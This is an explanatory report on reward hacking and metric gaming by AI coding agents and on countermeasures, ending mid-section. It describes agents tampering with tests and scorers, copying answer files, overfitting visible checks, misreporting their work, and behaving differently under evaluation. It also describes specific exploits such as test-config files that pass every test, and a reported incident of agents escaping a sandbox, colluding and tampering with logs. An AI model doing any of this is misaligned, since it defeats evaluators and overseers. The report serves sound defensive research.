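# Which countermeasures work against which kinds of metric gaming

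## Measures, gaming and the ways to counter it

Metric gaming means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. For example, a teacher may drill a class on likely exam questions, or an AI system that has to make software tests pass may rewrite the tests. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control. As Manheim notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have been the first to see that people exploit the figures used to judge them.

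The *goal* is what the people who set a measure want achieved, and the *measure* is the observable score that stands in for it. The *agent* is the person, organisation or AI system being scored. The *evaluator* is the person, program or model that produces the score. *Gaming* is raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system does it.

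### A repair and its tests

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit a program. The agent receives a bug report and the code, and has to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the scoring. Each problem comes from a public Python project and has two sets of tests. Tests in one set fail on the broken code and pass after a correct repair. Tests in the other set pass before and after a correct repair, and catch damage to the rest of the program. The agent has no access to the tests, and succeeds only if all of them pass.

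The measure is the test result, while the goal is a repair that the project's maintainers would keep. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human repairs that their projects had adopted). The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work. Not all of that gap is gaming, since an agent that honestly tries to fix the problem can also pass the tests with code too poor to keep. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests can also reject a repair that works, because projects write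 them to validate one specific change.

Gaming has higher stakes when the score is used to train the agent. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. The full sequence of steps in one attempt is a *trajectory*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its prediction is the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program such as a test suite computes the reward.

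If a shortcut passes the tests, training strengthens it, even if the model has no intention to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. Because the models' later training differed in other ways too, the comparison links the exploits to that stage but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning alone caused them.

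### Eight kinds of gaming

The coding agent can get an unearned pass in several ways. The most direct is *tampering*, which means changing the evaluator, its inputs or its reported result. For example, the agent edits a failing test, or rewrites the script that runs the suite so that it always reports success. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found interference with the test-running machinery in 8.25% of the training attempts it reviewed from one model.

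*Answer copying* means obtaining a reference answer instead of producing one. Bugs in public projects usually have a known fix, the *reference solution*, which an agent may find online or in the project's stored history. The Qwen Team saw agents retrieve solutions in 4.32% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Thaman describes a different task, in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps, whereas doing the search honestly took about eight.

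In *check overfitting*, the agent passes the known checks without producing the wider behaviour they are meant to test. For example, if a visible test expects the output 42 for a certain input, the agent writes code that returns 42 for that input and fails to handle any other. This was the most common of the behaviours in the Qwen Team's review, at 30% of attempts. A failed hidden test is weak evidence of check overfitting, because a genuine solution can also fail on cases its author overlooked. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed values that could not generalise.

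*Neglect* means shifting effort from unmeasured parts of the goal to measured ones. Tests rarely check whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, and METR's maintainers cited poor code quality as one of their main reasons for rejecting fixes that passed the tests.

*Misreporting* means making false claims or records about what was done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, overstated success was by far the most common fault. One agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them because each began with a comment. Some of these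 claims are surely mistakes, and they become gaming when an evaluator gives credit for the report.

An *invalid method* reaches a correct-looking result through reasoning or steps that do not support it. For example, an agent fixing a program that miscalculates dates might wrongly blame the time zone and make a change that happens to cancel the real error in every tested case. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that checks only outcomes gives the same reward to a rigorous deduction and to a guess with an invented justification.

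When a person or a language model does the scoring, an agent can use *evaluator persuasion*, shaping its work to look good to a judge who cannot verify it. When the Qwen Team had a model score web pages from their source code and screenshots, the agent in training learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. Yang and colleagues cite a simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised the judge's scores but not the simulator's accuracy.

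The last kind of gaming is *test recognition*, in which an agent behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. For example, the agent writes careful repairs when a repository looks like a benchmark but cuts corners in ordinary work. Each score may then be accurate for the attempt that produced it but misleading about how the agent works outside evaluations.

Researchers define gaming differently, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts writing code around the expected values in the test files as hacking, but not merely reading those files. Thaman's monitor flags any reading of the grader's own files.

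### Four mechanisms and their remedies

Those are things an agent does. A measure can also part from its goal when no one is trying to cheat, and in 2017 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, later gave them a more formal treatment, starting from the simplest model:

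measure = goal + error

The *regressional* mechanism follows from this equation alone. Suppose an evaluator grades repairs on a scale and its errors have nothing to do with real quality. Whoever picks the top grade picks partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, a repair with grade *m* has an expected quality of

*m* × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

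With equal variances this is half the grade, so a repair that scores two points above average is worth about one point above average. Garrabrant considered this effect the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. The top-scoring option is still the best bet. To get an unbiased estimate of how good it is, Garrabrant proposed choosing with one measure and estimating with a second whose error is independent of the first. The second measure's errors don't affect the choice, so they still average out among the chosen options.

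Whether the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice depends on how the measurement error is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that selection stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning roughly that extreme quality is more common than extreme mismeasurement. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, stronger selection becomes useless and then harmful. Gaming can produce very large errors. For example, a code repair that forces the test suite to report success gets a perfect score even though it may fix nothing.

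The *causal* mechanism arises when a measure is correlated with the goal but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. The padded web pages seem to be a similar case. If better pages tend to have more code, filler adds code without improving the page. The remedy is to check that the measure causes the goal before trying to raise it. Where that is impossible, one can sometimes use the measure to choose among existing options, without inducing anyone to change them.

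In the *extremal* case, a relation that held over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant advises limiting how hard one maximises, by taking an option with a high score but not one so high that it falls outside the familiar range. Quantilization does this by choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one, and regularization does it by penalising complex or unusual solutions.

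The *adversarial* mechanism needs a second party with aims of its own, such as the aspiring professional player who lies about height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the agent already has different aims and exploits its knowledge that someone will select on the measure. In the second, which they call cobra effects after a story about a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them, whoever sets the measure creates the problem by rewarding the agent for it. Training a coding agent on test results falls into this second category. Garrabrant offers only two ideas for countering the adversarial mechanism. One is to keep the measure secret, which might work against people but probably not against a superintelligent opponent. The other is to choose a measure so simple, and pursue it so hard, that an adversary has no room to interfere, but Garrabrant warns against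 relying on this and writes, "We understand very little about how to do this."

### Sorting by point of attack

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. It tentatively separates badly shaped incentives from corrupted information, where deceiving the person in charge is easier than doing the job. It also doubts that the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law, since a seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than one who is six foot three, and height is no worse a guide to ability among the tallest players. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already called the adversarial category less clear than the others, and that failures among several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

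That gives little help to someone choosing a defence, though it may be right about causes. All eight kinds of gaming can be adversarial, and a coding agent that edits a test needs a different defence from one that flatters a judge. More recent classifications sort by what the agent acts on. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploits that target surface features, the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator, or the environment of tools, tests and logs. *RH-Detect* (2026) draws on eleven datasets and groups the behaviours into six categories by type and target, but not by severity.

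Garrabrant's practical suggestion is secrecy. How much it helps to hide the tests from the coding agent depends heavily on where the agent attacks.

| Kind of gaming | What the agent acts on | Does hiding the tests stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The evaluator, its inputs or its result | No. An agent that can force a pass need not know the tests |
| Answer copying | A stored or published answer | No, unless the answer is out of reach too |
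| Check overfitting | The known checks | Largely, while the tests stay secret |
| Neglect | Parts of the goal that no check covers | Only if the hidden tests cover those parts |
| Misreporting | The account of the work | No. Tests of the code ignore the report |
| Invalid method | The steps behind the result | Sometimes, when a new case exposes the flaw |
| Evaluator persuasion | The judge's impression | No. Confident language works without the tests |
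| Test recognition | The signs that an evaluation is under way | No. The agent needs only those signs |

### Three ways to work against gaming

Access limits remove the opportunity to game a measure. Held-out tests (checks that nobody used while training, tuning or selecting the agent) prevent the agent from anticipating the check. Randomized audits do this too, and they also raise the chance of detecting gaming. Tamper-evident logs, several partly independent measures and process supervision mainly help with detection.

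Removing the opportunity to game a metric does not require judging the agent's motives or honesty. Thaman found that simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 88% in relative terms without lowering task success. In the log-file case, the same agent solved the problem honestly once it could no longer reach the grader's file. This approach does not block openings the designer has not thought of. The Qwen Team had removed later commits from project histories and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it, but the model still found other routes as it improved.

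An agent that can't foresee how its work will be checked is still free to act, but it can't tailor the work to the check. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed every visible check, but a recomputation on hidden data exposed the gaming.

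Detection catches gaming after it has happened, and its effect depends on the response. During training, the Qwen Team logged each attempt's commands, file accesses and edits, and penalised attempts that matched known shortcut patterns. On three versions of SWE-bench, passes that involved such a shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Total passes fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who watched only the test score would have concluded that the monitoring had made the model worse. The same monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so any shortcuts it missed were counted as clean.

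Developers often combine these approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process that tested each repair in a separate environment, so that changes to the agent's workspace could not reach the evaluator, and removed later history that might reveal the reference solution. A judge model then inspected the repairs that passed, and those that had passed by hacking received no reward.

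### What the defences cost

People who design measures for others have tried many of the same ideas. Manheim lists strategies for countering gaming and weighs them against qualities a measure should have, such as fairness, simplicity and how quickly participants learn their results.

*Diversification* adds further measures. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science, art and sport, and adding even a rough measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. But more measures make it harder for participants to know what to aim at, and extra exams don't help if pupils cheat on all of them in the same way. *Secrecy* hides the details of the measure from participants, who can still aim at the goal if they understand it. It reduces transparency and trust, and it becomes less effective as participants infer from the rewards what the evaluator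 is measuring, so Manheim recommends using a secret measure once and then changing it. *Post hoc specification* fixes the measure only after the work is finished. The rule can stay simple, but feedback comes late and the evaluator has more room for favouritism. Manheim suggests announcing the measure in advance, leaving only its weights or components to be chosen later, and having an uninvolved third party choose them.

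*Randomization* leaves part of the formula to chance, which makes exploiting any one component less rewarding. But it also makes rewards disproportionate to contributions, which people tend to resent. *Soft metrics* add human judgement. For example, programmers who rate one another will not reward fast, sloppy work the way a count of finished tasks does. Feedback can be quick, but the ratings take up working time and give people a reason to curry favour or undermine rivals.

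When training an AI system, fairness to the agent hardly matters and speed matters far more, because training needs scores for enormous numbers of attempts. The Qwen Team describes a similar conflict. Tests are easy to run in large numbers and fairly hard to fool, but they measure only a small part of what users want. Model judges measure more of it, but a stronger agent learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are good at judging what users want and are hard to fool, but they can't keep up with the volume.

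Manheim's remaining strategy, *limited maximisation*, fits none of the three ways of working. It reduces the pressure to raise the score but leaves the agent's opportunities for gaming and the checks unchanged. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target has less reason to harass customers than one on unlimited commission. But limits cause problems too. When regulators capped flight crews' duty hours, airlines began to schedule as close to the cap as they could, and crews may now work more than before. Some emissions schemes gave countries no reason to keep cutting emissions once they had met their targets.

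In the training of language models, limited maximisation usually takes the form of a penalty. Wang and colleagues give the standard version, in which the model maximises

reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is normally a copy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from that copy's, and a larger β keeps them closer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that such a limit guarantees only the quantity it controls. A cap on edits to a prompt, for instance, restricts the text, but someone still has to test how the text affects behaviour. Stopping early has a similar weakness, because true quality may begin to fall while the score is still rising. A developer who waits for the score to level off can therefore stop too late, and choosing the right moment takes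 evidence of quality that the optimisation has not used. A KL penalty can also miss an exploit that requires little drift from the model's former behaviour, such as a coding agent changing one line of a test script. The same survey observes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove such an exploit more directly than a penalty.

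## Access limits against tampering and copied answers

Access limits mainly counter tampering and answer copying, because both require the agent to reach something outside its task, either the evaluator or a stored answer. For example, a coding agent cannot change a test script if it has no permission to write to the file.

### The trust boundary

In computer security, a *trust boundary* separates the parts of a system that an untrusted party can control from the parts that others rely on. In an evaluation, it separates the agent and everything it can alter from the tests, the reference answers and the program that records the score. The task description and the code have to cross the boundary to reach the agent, and the finished work has to cross back to the evaluator. Gaming becomes possible when other things cross too, for example when the agent can read an answer file, or when the evaluator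 reads the result from a folder the agent can write to.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in SWE-bench. The evaluator applies the agent's repair inside a container, a closed-off software environment, then runs the tests there. It first restores the official test files, so editing those achieves nothing. But it leaves any other files the agent has created, and the testing tool automatically loads some kinds of configuration file. A short file of that kind can mark every test as passed.

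The most thorough remedy is a *separate environment* for the evaluator. When the agent finishes, the evaluator copies out only the submitted work and scores it in a container the agent has never touched. Stray files then have no effect. The submitted work still enters that container, though, and if it is code, the evaluator usually has to run it.

If the agent and the evaluator must share an environment, designers can make the tests and scoring scripts *read-only*. They can also record a hash of each script, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and refuse to score a run if the hash differs. Or they can *score from a clean copy* of the scripts kept elsewhere, so the agent's changes to its local copy don't affect the official score. These limits protect against tampering with the scripts, but they don't stop an agent from reading an answer.

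Against copied answers, designers *remove the answers* from the workspace, which for a bug repair means removing the project's later history as well as any answer files. They also *cut off the network*, because public projects publish their fixes. (No access limit can take away an answer that the model memorised in training.)

*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. In one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found a container that ran with full administrator rights and could control the host machine's container software, although the task only involved checking answers about a database. Excess permissions alone rarely break a benchmark, but they can allow an agent that exploits a minor flaw to take control of the host.

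### One limit for each route

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two of these limits in *RewardHackingAgents* to see what they block. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model by editing code, and the measure was the model's score on test data. The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small photographs, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents were two open language models, TinyLlama with about 1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with 7 billion.

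An agent in the workspace could get an unearned score in two ways. It could tamper with the evaluation script so that it reported a better number, or it could let the model see the test data or its labels during training, which is a form of answer copying. Atinafu and Cohen ran the tasks under four settings: with everything open, with the evaluator locked, with no access to the test data during training, and with both limits. Locking the evaluator meant noting any edits but scoring from a clean copy.

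A scripted attacker tried both routes, in 120 runs per setting for each model. Two natural agents, which had only an ordinary instruction to improve the metric, completed another 240 runs per setting and model. The results were the same for both models:

| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted copying of test data succeeded | Natural runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
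| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule against reading the test data prevented the agent from reading it, but neither limit gave any protection against the other attack. Someone who has secured the scoring script may think the evaluation is safe when the agent can still train on the answers.

The natural agents altered the evaluation in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some of these edits may have been clumsy rather than dishonest. Even so, in the settings where the edits took effect, reported scores were often well above the true ones. The absence of copying is weak evidence about current agents, since both models were small and old by 2026 standards.

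The experiment also included a control agent that changed nothing, and it never triggered a false alarm. With access unrestricted, its reported score still differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, with no sign of interference. Atinafu and Cohen label such cases inconclusive, because a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the natural agents by about 25–31%, and denying access to the test data added only a few percent. For the control agent, both limits together added about 2%, so most of the extra time came from the additional evaluation rounds and trusted checks that active agents triggered. The logging ran inside the agent's own process, so it could miss files that the agent read by launching another program. Atinafu and Cohen suggest enforcing the limits in the operating system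 instead.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, compared a wider set of limits using records of actual exploits. They started from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks and had people review 456 in detail. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of these, often in several separate episodes. This is not a natural rate, because the collection includes exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited. For each episode, Zheng and colleagues worked out which of six limits would have blocked the exploit on its own.

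| Limit used alone | Exposed tasks it would have closed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the evaluator | 82–95% for each of four problems: leaked information, agent control of trusted files, undeclared material reaching the evaluator, and scores from an untrusted source |
| Hiding the evaluator's files until scoring | Most of the information leaks that a separate environment closes |
| Read-only task files | About a third of those where the agent could control trusted files |
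| No administrator rights for the agent | Roughly half of those with leaks or agent control of trusted files |
| Restricting low-level system operations | 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network traffic | 2% |

These figures were reconstructed without rerunning the agents, and an agent that lost one route might have found another. The network figure is low partly because nearly all exploits in the collection used something already inside the environment. Network access matters much more when the task is to repair a public project whose fix is online.

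### Patches and shared environments

Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor, BenchJack, to find such openings before any agent uses them. It directs a coding agent to first map how the benchmark produces a score and where the tested agent's output enters that process. The coding agent then searches for known types of flaw, and finally builds and runs an exploit to see what score it gets. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

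BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
- The answers come with the test.
- The evaluator executes text that the agent wrote.
- A model acting as judge can mistake part of the agent's answer for instructions.
- The scorer accepts answers that match only loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps, for example when a crash does not count as a failure.
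- The evaluator trusts output that the agent could have forged.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench for command-line work, WebArena for web browsing and OSWorld for desktop software. It reported 219 distinct flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds of flaw, but just one could make an entire benchmark exploitable.

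A second coding agent then tried to patch the benchmarks. The original exploit stopped working on almost all of them. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, only four patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that stayed secure had strong isolation, scoring that gave the same result every time, and strict rules for reading the agent's output. Patches failed on benchmarks with riskier original designs, such as those that ran the agent and the evaluator in the same process. A patch blocks one way of interfering, but the agent keeps the access that made it possible and can look for another. Fixing this requires redesigning the benchmark so that the evaluator runs outside the agent's process.

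The four benchmarks that held up best were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, but the audit lists an isolation failure among SWE-bench Pro's major flaws. Some isolation failures can apparently be repaired without rebuilding the benchmark from scratch.

On those four, three rounds of attacking and patching brought the hackable share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but it misses some. Zheng and colleagues compared it with their own system, BenchShield, on tasks with known exploits, with BenchJack's exploit-building stage switched off. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack identified every step for 23% of the exploits, compared with 77% for BenchShield.

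Wang and colleagues also offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 questions. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a flaw.

### What software can check about a boundary

BenchShield is meant to supply evidence that a particular run stayed within the benchmark's limits, which good benchmark design alone does not prove. It divides every evaluation into the same sequence of stages: setup, the agent's work, submission, scoring, score collection, and the release of logs or feedback. For each task, it records which files belong to the agent, which belong to the evaluator, and what the agent may submit.

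Six rules then apply:

1. Protected information stays hidden from the agent.
2. The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the evaluator.
3. Only declared submissions reach the scoring stage.
4. The score comes from a trusted source.
5. A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files do not carry protected information into later attempts.

Zheng and colleagues wrote these rules in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems, and used a program to check the possible states of their model. In the model, a safe configuration never breaks a rule, and an honest agent can still finish the task. The check does not verify the actual containers, which must enforce the permissions they report.

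Before a run, BenchShield traces every path by which protected information could reach the agent or the agent could influence the score. During the run, it uses records from the host system to determine which of those paths the agent took, because an agent can work honestly on a task that can be exploited. In a test of 144 runs, BenchShield gave a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a deliberate exploit as clean, though it wrongly flagged three honest runs. A language model given only the transcript, without the host's records, was right 36% of the time.

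A seventh condition, which BenchShield records but cannot enforce, is that the accepted result must mean what the benchmark's designers intended. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a run can stay within every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion. None of the six access limits in their comparison helped with this, or with evaluators that treat an error as a pass.

In two examples from Terminal-Bench 3, agents gamed the task even though the evaluator was isolated. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by a program. Its submission contained a setting that switched off the central check. The evaluator received the submission by the permitted route, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded full marks for an invalid proof. In the second, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's data referred to the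 same customer. The task allowed network access, and the agent found the hidden labels in a public repository and derived its answer from them. The submission was correct and passed all ten tests. Nothing in the file distinguished it from an honest solution, so only a record of how the agent produced it could reveal the copying.

### Keeping answers out of reach

Deleting the answer file is often not enough. To check that a coding task works, developers build the project with the reference solution applied, which can leave traces of the solution in logs, compiled files and caches. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes removing these traces from reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the outside libraries that the project needed. Xiaomi also deleted project history from after the task's starting point and blocked network access to published fixes.

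A "hack agent" then searched the prepared environments for remaining leaks. It found many routes that the cleaning had missed and that Xiaomi had not seen in training. The team repeated the cleaning and the search until the hack agent could find no working exploit in any environment. During training, a grading model set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout.

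That figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed, and there is some evidence against it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If this also holds for the environments Xiaomi trained on, the hack agent missed a great deal.

IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar cleaning, along with software that blocks forbidden operations before they run. The software notifies the agent of each block so that it can continue without the prohibited material. The blocking rules are based on hacks that IQuest Research has already observed, so they don't cover new methods. For tasks that involve recreating a program from its compiled version, the team took a simpler approach and created a new container holding only the compiled program and its documentation. This leaves a designer with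 fewer leftovers to overlook than cleaning the original project would.

IQuest Research gives no figures for how well these precautions worked, but it had good reason to take them. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier IQuest model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, and that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' history.

Gui cites work by the coding-tool company Cursor in which blocking access to project history and the web substantially lowered scores. One model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, rather than from preventing copying.

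Some tasks require network access, such as BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Designers of such tests can block particular sites, but an agent that can search the web may find another copy of the answers.

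### Agents that keep looking

Access limits can make gaming fail without stopping agents from trying it. Gui tested eight recent models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 difficult repairs to three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Each agent worked in a disposable container without administrator rights or a network connection. It could read the code and propose a repair but not change any files. Gui had removed all later history from the projects, including deleted material that version control normally keeps for a while, so the agents could not find the answers there.

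Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The agents usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. They first looked for later versions in the project's history, then searched the version-control system's internal storage, and then the rest of the file system. Some also tested whether the network was really closed. In 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models tried to find the answer. The other two tasks were among the easiest, correcting a malformed email address and adding a label for an image format.

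In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark, so the fix might still be somewhere in the stored history. It searched several places, found nothing and made its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a published fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it confirmed that the connection was closed, looked for later versions in the local copy, and then worked out the repair from the code. The limits didn't change the agents' inclination to look for an existing fix, but they could finish only by solving the task themselves.

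Gui's categories probably include some innocent behaviour. Listing the installed software can be a normal part of fixing a build problem, as Gui accepts for one of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the listed behaviours only on that task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. This seems too strong, because Cursor found recurring patterns of reward hacking when it had an auditing model examine 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on another benchmark. Opus 4.8 may search less when there is little to find, or the two studies may have used it differently.

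Gui thinks the models learned the searching as a shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, and different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits this explanation, but the study did not examine how any of them was trained. It also left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen family.

Blocking individual routes can lead agents to look for others. MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Gui also cites audits in which cutting off the network did not end the attempts, but instructions naming the forbidden sources reduced them.

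The habit of searching the whole file system matters outside evaluations too. Gui points out that such a search finds little in a sealed container, but on a developer's own computer it could reach private files, other projects and passwords.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Access limits are software, and a sufficiently capable agent can attack them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn security flaws into working attacks. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the tests took place in a restricted research environment and that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had to do this to measure the models' ability, but much of the protection then depended on the environment's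 own limits.

The agents found and combined security flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own evaluation.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

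The agents had little need for stolen answers. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results, and even tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents probably broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hiding the scorer had kept its rules from the agents, but it had also given them a reason to look for those rules.

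The boundary between the test environment and the outside world failed here, and so did the boundary between the agents. The second failure allowed one agent's discovery to help hundreds of others. A designer who considers only what a single agent could do in a single sandbox would underestimate this kind of attack.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It plans to tighten network and access controls across all its research systems, confine running code within several layers, and regularly run automated attacks on its own defences. It also plans to improve alerts and monitor the models' written reasoning more closely, so that people can respond if an agent gets through the limits again.

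## Held-out and secret tests against passing only the known checks

An agent can respect every access limit and still pass the checks it knows about without doing the full job. The usual defence against this check overfitting is to score the finished work with checks that weren't used to produce it.

### Four ways to hide a test

People call several different kinds of test "hidden." A *held-out* test is one that nobody used while training, tuning or selecting the agent. A *secret* test is one whose contents neither the agent nor its developer knows. A *fresh* test is one that did not exist when the agent's training ended. A *private* test is one that its owner has not published.

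A test can have one of these properties without the others. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent during a run, but the tests and fixes come from public projects, so a model may have trained on them. A company's private benchmark stops being held out once the company uses it to choose between model versions. Each reported score on a secret test also reveals some information about the test.

### Why the winner looks too good

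Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, all equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. The developer gives each version the same 500-item test and keeps the one with the highest score. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 65.5%, 5.5 points too high.

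A second test with 500 new items exposes the inflation because the winner's luck on the first test does not carry over, so its expected score is 60%. This score also varies by about 2.2 points, so a small drop between the tests is weak evidence of inflation. Choosing among 1,000 versions would raise the inflation to about 7 points, while using 5,000 items in the first test instead would cut it to under 2.

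The calculation assumes that the versions fail on different items, but versions of the same model tend to fail on many of the same ones. Their scores therefore differ less, and selection inflates the best score less.

Overfitting to held-out data can happen without cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes testing many models and reporting only the best as a well-known cause. Deliberately overfitting to the known checks usually leaves a much larger gap between scores on those checks and scores on other tests. For example, a program that returns stored answers can pass every visible test and fail almost all the others.

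### How scores leak a hidden test

A hidden test gives an unbiased estimate only until its results influence the work. Once a developer changes the model in response to a score, the next version depends slightly on the hidden items, even if nobody has looked at them.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, has to deal with this constantly. Participants receive the test examples without the correct labels and submit predictions. Kaggle uses some of the labels for a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboard that needs no machine learning at all:

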